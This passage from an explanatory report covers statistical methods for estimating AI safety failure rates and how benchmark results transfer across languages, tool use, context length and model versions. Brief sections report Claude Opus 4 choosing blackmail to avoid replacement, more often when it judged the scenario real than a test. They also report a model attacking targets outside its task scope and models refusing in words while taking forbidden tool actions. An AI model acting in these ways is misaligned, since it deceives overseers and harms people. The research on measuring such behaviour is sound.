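Ten thousand runs of every prompt are also too expensive for most evaluations. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because it draws outputs from an altered copy of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, and q(x) is the copy's, the estimated failure rate from k outputs is

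(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 runs, the copy fails half the time, and the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each harmful output. In 500 runs, the copy produces about 250 harmful outputs, each of which counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. That adds up to 0.05 failures in 500 runs, or 1 in 10,000. If the original were run 500 times, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

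Real outputs don't all have the same ratio p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is noisy if a few outputs have very large ratios. The copy must be able to produce every harmful output that the original can, and if it rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

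In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They excluded requests that produced no harmful response in those 10,000 runs, so the comparison can't show whether the method works for failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling.

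Their results also show how large the differences between prompts can be. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it was 1 in 5,000 for the original wording and 45% for the worst of the 25 rewordings, a difference that repeating the original wording could not have revealed.

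A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of many future prompts will be. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

If 1 prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, there is a 99% chance that 5,000 new prompts will include at least one such prompt. When there are so many new prompts that the worst is likely to be worse than any in the test set, the developer has to extrapolate. The developer can use extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods, to fit a curve to the largest observed values and extend it. The prediction depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond those values and on new prompts coming from the same population as the old ones.

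Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both parts. The second part was also only slightly more than twice the size of the first, whereas a product may receive thousands of times as many queries as its developer tested.

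### Guaranteed bounds and fair scores

Importance sampling gives an estimate that may be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the probability of failure for one prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying these probabilities across a response gives its exact probability. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. Any harmful responses they miss would only add to the total, so the sum is a valid lower bound even if the search works badly.

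With a budget of 1,000 generated word fragments per experiment, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so the Clopper-Pearson interval had a lower bound of zero and an upper bound between 4% and 28%. The new method usually found a lower bound above zero, but the highest was about 1 in 750,000. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can fail, but deciding whether to release it requires an upper bound, which the method doesn't improve. The guarantee also holds only if the judge is always right. In several experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words, so even a response that used one of them in a warning would have counted as harmful.

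Comparing methods for estimating a rare failure rate requires deciding which errors are worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared four methods on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used tiny models with one to four layers, for which earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion runs per input distribution. An event occurred when a particular word fragment was the model's most likely next one, so the comparison didn't involve harmful behaviour.

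Two of the methods often estimated exactly zero, which some standard scoring formulas can't handle. Parulekar and Liu's formula gives a finite penalty in those cases, and its setting α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Leaving aside the small correction for zeros, a tenfold underestimate is penalized as much as a tenfold overestimate when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times as much when α is 2. Their new method was the best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third when α was 1.5, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when α was 2.

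Bühlmann derived the credibility weight using squared error, which penalises a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 1% has 100 times the squared error of an estimate of 0.01%. For rare and serious failures, a developer might reasonably choose a more cautious estimate than the credibility formula gives.

### Counting output noise in the credibility weight

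Bühlmann's formula already includes output noise if a developer runs each in-house prompt once, because the within-system variance s² for single runs equals B + W. It goes wrong if the developer counts repeated runs as new tests. The correct calculation replaces s²/n with B/n + W/(nr), which makes the weight

Z = τ²/(τ² + B/n + W/(nr))

For the group with a mean failure rate of 12% and a standard deviation between systems of 4 points, suppose s² divides equally into B and W, at 0.052 each. If a developer runs 60 prompts once each and observes a 5% failure rate, Z is 0.48 and the estimate is 8.6%. If the developer runs each prompt 10 times and still observes a 5% failure rate, the correct Z is 0.63 and the estimate is 7.6%, because the 600 runs are equivalent to about 109 independent tests. Treating them as 600 independent tests would give a Z of 0.90 and an estimate of 5.7%.

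The developer has to subtract output noise, along with other chance variation, from the observed spread between systems on a shared benchmark. If every system takes the same 100 prompts once and W is 0.052, output noise raises the observed standard deviation between systems from 4 points to about 4.6. Using 4.6 in the formula raises Z to 0.55 and lowers the estimate to 8.1%. On a much larger benchmark, the effect matters only for small categories of prompts.

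A developer can't calculate this correction from a benchmark that publishes only one score per system. If the benchmark also published results from a second pass, the developer could estimate W for each system. If a second pass on every system costs too much, the developer can run the benchmark twice on its own system and use the resulting W as a rough estimate for the others, as long as their failure rates and temperature settings are similar.

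## Experiments on whether a risk profile carries over to a new setting

Combining 3 failures in 60 in-house tests with a benchmark average of 12% makes sense only if failure rates in the benchmark's setting help predict failure rates in the developer's. Researchers can check this by giving the same systems the same requests in two settings, such as English and Swahili, or with and without tools. When the setting changes, all the systems' failure rates sometimes rise or fall together. In other cases, their ranking changes, or they fail in ways the benchmark doesn't test for.

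### What each kind of change does to borrowing

If a new setting changes every system's odds of failure by about the same factor, the developer can rescale the benchmark. Suppose the odds double for a few systems tested in both settings. The group average of 12% then becomes 21.4%, and a between-system standard deviation of 4 points grows to about 6.4. With the rescaled benchmark, 3 failures in 60 tests give a credibility estimate of 11.6% instead of 8.6%. A developer with a release threshold of 10% would wrongly release the system if it left out the adjustment.

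Rescaling isn't enough if the ranking changes, because a system's own benchmark score then reveals less about that system. How much it reveals depends on the correlation ρ between the systems' failure rates in the two settings. If the rates have the same mean m and standard deviation τ in both, the best straight-line prediction for a system with a benchmark rate of x is

m + ρ(x − m), with a standard deviation of τ√(1 − ρ²)

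Suppose the developer's system fails 4% of the benchmark, m is 12% and τ is 4 points. If ρ is 0.9, the predicted in-house rate is 4.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If ρ is 0.2, the prediction is 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the developer has learned almost nothing from running the system on the benchmark.

A shared benchmark provides no data on types of failure it doesn't cover. A benchmark of chat prompts can't record an unauthorised bank transfer, for example, so the rate of such transfers is unknown rather than zero. The developer can still borrow benchmark data for the failures it does cover, but has only its own tests to estimate the transfer rate. If 20 of the 60 tests gave the system an opportunity to make an unauthorised transfer and it never did, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

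### Language

A change of language can have all three effects at once. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate them with a version of item response theory:

log-odds of a safe response = αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + gᵢₗ)]

As in TinyBenchmarks, θ describes model j, and α and β describe prompt i. Here, θ represents how safe the model is. A language l other than English adds three terms. The shift γ is the same for every model and prompt, δ varies by model and can change the ranking, and g varies by prompt. If g is large for a whole group of similar prompts, English tests understate that type of failure.

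Zhang and colleagues ran 315 harmful prompts in ten languages on 61 model configurations, repeating each prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses. Earlier research had led them to expect more failures in languages with little training data, and GPT models did often fail most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The 22 configurations represent fewer distinct models, because many are the same model at different temperatures, and 16 are Grok. Still, a developer that applied a standard upward adjustment for Bengali to the English failure rate of a product built on Grok would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

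Some information did carry over. When Zhang and colleagues hid one language from their statistical model, it still separated safe from unsafe responses in that language fairly well, scoring 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they hid one company's models instead, it scored 0.834, slightly below the 0.863 from simply using the other companies' results on the same prompt in the same language. This supports running other companies' models on one's own tests, although the score measures only how well a method ranks responses by how likely they are to be unsafe, not how often failures happen.

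Adding prompts in three other languages to the English ones changed model rankings only modestly in *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026), which scored 14 models from 0 (full compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (refusal). An external filter blocked every prompt for two of the models, so only 12 scores describe the models themselves. Expanding the set from 670 to 2,680 prompts lowered those 12 scores by an average of 0.03. The rank correlation between the English-only and four-language results, calculated from the published scores, was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order and around 0 means unrelated orders. The safest and least safe models kept their places. Most of the movement was in the middle, where several models' scores were too close for 670 prompts to separate them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, falling from 0.65 to 0.53.

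New prompts in the same language changed the ranking more. When Naphade and colleagues replaced the benchmark's 2024 prompts with more realistic ones, the 12 models' English scores fell by an average of 0.07, and the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.69. Kimi K2 dropped from second place to seventh. Predicting the new scores from the old ones would have given a typical error of 0.10, or 0.07 after subtracting the average change. Most of the error arose because the models' scores changed by different amounts, which rescaling can't correct.

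One model can be a large exception to an otherwise fairly consistent ranking. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and on versions of them in up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers to the English originals, but its rate on the translated versions was 13.7%, the highest of the eight. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate in English, 13.0%, and 5.3% after translation. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 0.5% in both. The rank correlation between English and translated rates is 0.33 for all eight models but 0.80 without Olmo. English results were therefore a fair guide to the order of the other seven models, but Olmo's developer could not have predicted its high translated rate from its perfect English score. The translated versions also replaced some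 of the harmful terms, so language may not account for the whole difference.

Neuwinger and colleagues also compared generic terms with local ones, such as the names of organisations in the country concerned. With the rest of the wording fixed, the two versions caused unsafe answers about equally often. But fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded with at least one version succeeded with both, so a developer that looked only at the average would miss that many of the failures were different.

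Small in-house sets can detect only the larger language effects. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. The Wilson interval for English runs from 0% to 4.9%. Swahili had 8 unsafe responses, a difference from English that chance alone would rarely produce (paired test, p = 0.008). The 5 in Tagalog are less conclusive (p = 0.06).

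Translation can also change what a test measures. The same experiment originally included 25 copyright requests, but the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba song lyrics, so its failure to reproduce them had nothing to do with safety. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. One of the benchmark's worst errors changed a request to "hot-wire a car" into a request to warm one.

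A developer also cannot use a model's general ability in a language as a substitute for safety tests. Across ten frontier models, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 34.5% in English, 43.9% in German and 48.3% in Spanish. After removing each model's and each language's average, the researchers found almost no correlation (−0.03) between general knowledge scores and attack success.

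Even within one language, the safer system can depend on the task. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* describes a comparison of the Norwegian model Borealis with Google's Gemma 3 for use in the public sector. Borealis did better on healthcare and public services, while Gemma did better on several tests of Norwegian language. The choice of judge affected the absolute scores more than it affected the difference between the two models. This partly supports carrying over differences between systems to a new setting, rather than their failure rates.

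### Long and indirect requests

Most safety benchmarks state the harmful request outright. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared such requests with ones whose purpose the model had to reconstruct from several pieces of text. They gave 15 models the same 100 requests in both forms, at three lengths. They counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the worst of five scores, so partial help counted as safe.

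| Length of the text | Safe responses, direct | Safe responses, reconstructed | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99.9% | 55.6% | 44.4 points (40.4 to 48.4) |
| 16,000 tokens | 95.9% | 43.2% | 52.6 points (49.2 to 56.0) |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5% | 41.9% | 52.6 points (49.2 to 56.1) |

Three of the models solved 95% to 100% of harmless tasks in the same form as the reconstructed requests, so the models didn't simply fail to understand those requests.

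The intervals are narrow because they describe new requests to the same 15 models. A developer with a different model faces much more uncertainty. At the shortest length, the average share of safe responses to reconstructed requests ranged from 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91% for GPT-OSS-120B, with a standard deviation between models of 27 points. The average gap of 44 points would be a poor correction for almost any of these models.

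The direct requests couldn't have revealed which models would do badly, because every model scored at or near 100% on them. Borrowing from such a benchmark is dangerous. Because the models hardly differ on it, Bühlmann's formula would give nearly all the weight to their near-perfect average, and a developer that saw failures in its own long-document tests would dismiss them as bad luck.

Length also affected the ranking. For reconstructed requests, model rankings on the shortest and longest texts had a rank correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B fell from first place to ninth, while GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The amount of reasoning a developer allows can matter even more than length. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe responses 12% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 63% at its high one.

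Fu and colleagues found that their results held up well when they changed the tests but kept the setting. When a different model wrote the test texts, GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe responses differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points across nine combinations of length and structure. When they extended the experiment to 520 requests on three models, the average share of safe responses to reconstructed requests fell from 80.6% at the shortest length to 47.3% at the longest, while the share for direct requests fell only from 100% to 97.4%.

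### From chat to tools

A system that can use tools may cause harm through its actions as well as its words. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and changed the setting in steps. An agent-style system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had little effect alone, changing refusal rates by −2 to +8 points. Giving the models the relevant tools lowered refusal rates by 6 to 39 points, even though the models were told to reply in conversation. With tools and an instruction to use them, refusal rates were 16 to 84 points lower than in chat.

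Part of the fall in refusals could come from a change in scoring. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to assess the chat responses but checked for particular tool calls once tools were available. The scoring change can't explain why the models reacted so differently. In chat, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests and Gemma 4 12B refused 93.5%. With tools, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma refused 78.0%. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between refusal rates in the two settings was 0.24.

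The comparison-model method described earlier would have been far off on these figures. It assumes that the ratio of two systems' odds of failure stays the same across settings. In chat, Llama's odds of failing to refuse were 0.9 times Gemma's. Gemma failed to refuse 22% of the requests with tools, so the method would have predicted about 20% for Llama, but Llama failed to refuse 90.4%.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of requests refused in chat for which the matching request with tools led to a forbidden action. The study tested five open models on 384 sets of matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The share ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3 14B, and every 95% interval was within 9 points of the estimate. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B both refused about 75% of requests in chat, but Llama's share was only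 22.9%. The tool prompts named specific tools, so they differed from the chat prompts in wording as well as setting.

Command R's low failure rate would probably understate the risk in a product that uses tools constantly. The model made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

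A model with tools can also refuse in words while carrying out the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, built a benchmark for this combination. A judge that reads only the text would mark such a response as safe, so the developer can't estimate how often this happens by rescaling chat results, however many it has, and has to record tool calls in its own tests.

### System prompts and fine-tuning

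The system prompt is the easiest thing for a developer to change, but the effect of changing it depends heavily on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral system prompt with one that added safety reminders. The reminders lowered the share of chat refusals that turned into forbidden actions from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. The two models therefore looked equally risky under the neutral prompt but very different once the reminders were added. For Qwen3 14B, the share fell from 63% to 39%, which is still far too high for most uses.

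Fine-tuning for safety had a more consistent effect in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments. They trained four small instruction-tuned models on examples of refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then on preferences between the models' own answers. On their multilingual version of HarmBench, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo 3 7B and from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four models stayed in the same order but ended less than 2 points apart. The training helped nearly as much in languages it hadn't included, which is good evidence that some improvements carry over. A developer that used Olmo's old failure rate as a prior for the new version would have overstated the risk sevenfold. It would also have missed that the share of harmless requests Olmo refused had risen from 2.7% to 19.8%, which was a new problem.

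A change that works in the benchmark's setting may work much less well elsewhere. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The original model gave safe responses to 72% of direct requests, and both trained versions did so for 100%. On reconstructed requests, one version gave safe responses 82% of the time and the other 55%.

### New versions

A new version of a system can behave very differently from the last one, even on the same tests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that AISI had compared a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a fully simulated environment, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%. These percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs of each model, in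 which case the Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Averaging the two versions would give about 18%, which is a poor estimate for either. OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse were switched off for Astra, so its figure doesn't describe the public product.

Whether a newer version of a model is safer than the older one can depend on the setting. In Fu and colleagues' short texts, Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to 27% of reconstructed requests, compared with 8% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the longest texts, the newer model responded safely to 6% and the older one to 22%. But GPT-5.2 was safer than GPT-5.1 at both lengths, by 13 and 17 percentage points.

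Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of reliability, which included whether a model behaved the same way from run to run, improved only slightly. Better task performance therefore doesn't show how much of a model's old record still applies after an update. The developer has to decide that, as a robotaxi operator does after updating its software.

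### When a system recognises a test

Even when an in-house test matches actual use in language, tools and software version, the system may be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92.

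Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the system does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. These beliefs may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic didn't assign them at random, and whatever led the model to call the situation real in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely.

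If a system recognises a share r of the tests, fails those at a rate f₁ and fails the others at a rate f₂, its expected score is

r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Suppose a model recognises 60% of the developer's tests and never fails those, but fails 12.5% of the rest. Its expected failure rate across all the tests is 5%. If it behaves in actual use as it does on the tests it doesn't recognise, its true failure rate is 12.5%, which the tests underestimate by 7.5 percentage points.

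The number of tests doesn't appear in this formula. The typical error, combining luck and bias, is about 8.0 points with 60 tests and still 7.5 with 6,000 tests of the same kind. The larger set may be more misleading. The Wilson interval for 3 failures in 60 includes the true rate, while the interval for 300 in 6,000 runs from 4.5% to 5.6% and excludes it. The credibility estimate also moves closer to the biased result as tests accumulate.

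Borrowing won't remove the bias if other systems recognise the benchmark too. The group average would then also be too low, so close agreement between the two sources wouldn't show that the estimate is unbiased. To estimate the bias, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as tests built from real conversations or records of failures in use.

### How far rankings held

The table lists the comparisons that included at least four models. The last column gives rank correlations calculated from the published results. Those based on four or five models are very rough.

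| Change of setting | Models | Size of the change | Did the ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to a mix of four languages | 12 | Safety score down 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Mostly (0.88) |
| 2024 prompts to newer prompts, both in English | 12 | Safety score down 0.07 on average | Partly (0.69) |
| English to translated prompts in up to 60 languages | 8 | From 8 points fewer unsafe answers to 14 points more | Not overall (0.33), but mostly without Olmo (0.80) |
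| Short to long texts, direct requests | 15 | Safe responses down 5 points on average | Unclear, because all started at or near 100% |
| Direct to reconstructed requests, short texts | 15 | Safe responses down 44 points on average | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Short to long texts, reconstructed requests | 15 | Safe responses down 14 points on average | Partly (0.68) |
| Chat to tool use | 8 | Refusals down 16 to 84 points | Hardly (0.24) |
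| Neutral to safety-focused system prompt, with tools | 5 | Forbidden actions after a chat refusal down 2 to 26 points | Partly (0.67) |
| Before and after the same safety fine-tuning | 4 | Unsafe answers down 1 to 19 points | Yes (1.0) |

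## Studies of what shared safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark of 12,000 independent prompts gives a very precise failure rate. If a system fails 12% of them, the 95% interval runs from 11.4% to 12.6%, while 3 failures in 60 in-house tests give a 95% interval of 1.7% to 13.7%. But precision only means that repeated measurements agree closely. An average of 12% is still inaccurate, meaning far from the true value, if comparable systems would fail 7% or 17% of the time in the developer's own setting.

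A benchmark has construct validity if its scores represent what it is meant to measure, such as "safety" or "bias". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found weaknesses in the definitions, tasks and scoring that undermine claims based on the benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on this review, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

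### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that introduced safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they recorded which risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how its scores relate to harm in the world. Two team members first coded ten benchmarks independently and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the work and checked one another's coding. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

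| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) |
| Tests only for known types of failure | 170 (81%) |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail proportion | 166 (79%) |
| Tests single exchanges | 143 (68%) |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) |

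Credibility weighting depends on pass/fail proportions, and using them is not in itself a flaw. Yu and colleagues object to treating them as probabilities of harm in actual use. Their ten recommendations include stating a benchmark's blind spots, searching for unanticipated failures, justifying severity scales, recording the exact versions of models and judges, and revising the tests with the people the harms affect. They also advise adding a safety margin when applying a benchmark result to actual use.

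Another recommendation is to weight failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs. On AIR-BENCH 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations, sexual content was about 7.5 times as common as violence or extremism. Multiplying each non-refusal rate by the category's frequency gives about 10 non-refusals per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1 per 1,000 for violence or extremism. Although the refusal rates are almost the same, users would encounter non-refusals for sexual content more than eight times as often.

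This calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests in each category as often as it refuses the benchmark's. It also conflicts with the review's other suggestion that benchmark failure rates are lower bounds on the risk in use. The benchmark failure rate of 17.4% corresponds to about 1% of actual queries, because most users never ask for anything harmful.

### Responses that are neither safe nor harmful

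A judge often has to label a response that neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) studied how these labels affect the scores of 26 small open models, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters. The models took five sets of tests, totaling 741,312 evaluations. Three-quarters of these came from SALAD-Bench, which has 21,318 prompts. The others were AIR-BENCH 2024, HarmBench, a set of 100 short prompts called Simple Safety Tests, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Except on BBQ, a harmful response scored 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1.

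GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gave harmful responses to 7% of the AIR-BENCH prompts, safe ones to 24% and ambiguous ones to 69%. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much more capable model, the shares were 43%, 50% and 7%. Their scores depend heavily on how the benchmark counts ambiguous responses:

| Treatment of ambiguous responses | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Half marks | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Counted as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |
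| Counted as safe | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Left out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Depending on the definition, GPT-2 Small's failure rate is either 7% or 76%, and no number of extra prompts would settle which is right.

Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings under several treatments like these. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, a model's best and worst ranks were an average of 7.4 places apart among the 16 models that two judges had scored. On Simple Safety Tests, where only 6% of the labels were ambiguous, the average gap was less than one place.

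Ambiguous labels were more common when a model's response was less fluent or less related to the prompt. On HarmBench, a statistical model trained on responses from 20 of the language models predicted which responses from the other six would be ambiguous. Its balanced accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. A weak model can therefore look fairly safe because it can't write a usable answer.

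To discourage this, Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the average score by the share of responses that were not ambiguous. The adjusted score can rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. On HarmBench, H2O's Danube2 gave harmful responses 51% of the time and OPT-125M 1% of the time, but their adjusted scores are 0.21 and 0.11. Shaik and colleagues present the adjusted score as a diagnostic, not a measure of safety. Publishing all three shares would be more useful, because a developer could then apply its own definition of failure to the other systems. The problem is smaller for larger models, which had much lower ambiguity rates in published AIR-BENCH results.

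### Safety scores that track general ability

*Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), was the first systematic study of the overlap between safety and ability. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, weighted to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ability score and the score on each safety benchmark, where higher meant safer.

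Ren and colleagues found that scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both are higher than the average correlation among the ability benchmarks, which was about 0.68. The correlation was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behaviour in text adventure games, and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in ability as progress on safety, and they recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with ability.

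When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, a group's average score depends on how capable its models are. A developer who borrowed an average from much larger models to evaluate a small one would therefore need to include capability as a predictor. The benchmark can still be useful, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents.

Later studies confirm that some safety benchmarks track ability, but the relationship varies widely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the group grew to 40.

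The scoring formula can also determine how strongly a benchmark tracks ability. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Among 20 models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

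F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so a model can score 0.69 without judging the records. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

### Benchmarks with the same label

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard tests from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same concept to correlate, and discriminant validity requires those measures to correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other concepts.

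In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four with formatting problems. Ability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models similarly. But among safety benchmarks labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias", many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. Even so, a developer can't substitute one bias benchmark for another.

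Desai and colleagues modelled the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a subject label and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by a model judge. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label. When they classified formats only by whether they used a model judge, a shared label no longer predicted agreement. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because they use similar judges, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

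Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among benchmarks for agents. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm and the worst score on R-Judge for recognising safe behaviour. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which improves weak models' scores. Benchmarks can agree better when they measure more similar behaviour. After adjustment for the models' ability, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because only eight organisations made the models.

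Correlations from a handful of models can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in an early group of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of these groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Judge error, contamination and selective reporting

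Shaik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge the same 6,400 HarmBench responses. GPT-4o labelled 6.8% harmful and Llama 15.6%. In 261 cases, Llama labelled a response harmful and GPT-4o labelled it safe, while the reverse happened twice. Without human labels, it is unclear which rate is closer to the truth, but the gap of 8.8 percentage points means that at least one is off by 4.4 points or more.

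The two judges contradicted each other outright on 11% of the responses in Simple Safety Tests, compared with 4% in HarmBench. But the contradictions split almost evenly, 92 one way and 85 the other, so they barely affected the average.

Contamination happens when a model has trained on a benchmark's prompts or answers, and a fixed public set is especially vulnerable to it. *AIR-BENCH Live* found that the average safety score of 12 models fell by 0.07 when newer prompts replaced those from 2024. Contamination may have inflated the scores on the old prompts, but the newer prompts were also more realistic, so they may have been harder. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also testing models that predate the old prompts' release. If those models' scores fell just as much, the new prompts would probably be harder, whereas a drop only among later models would make contamination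 or tuning more likely.

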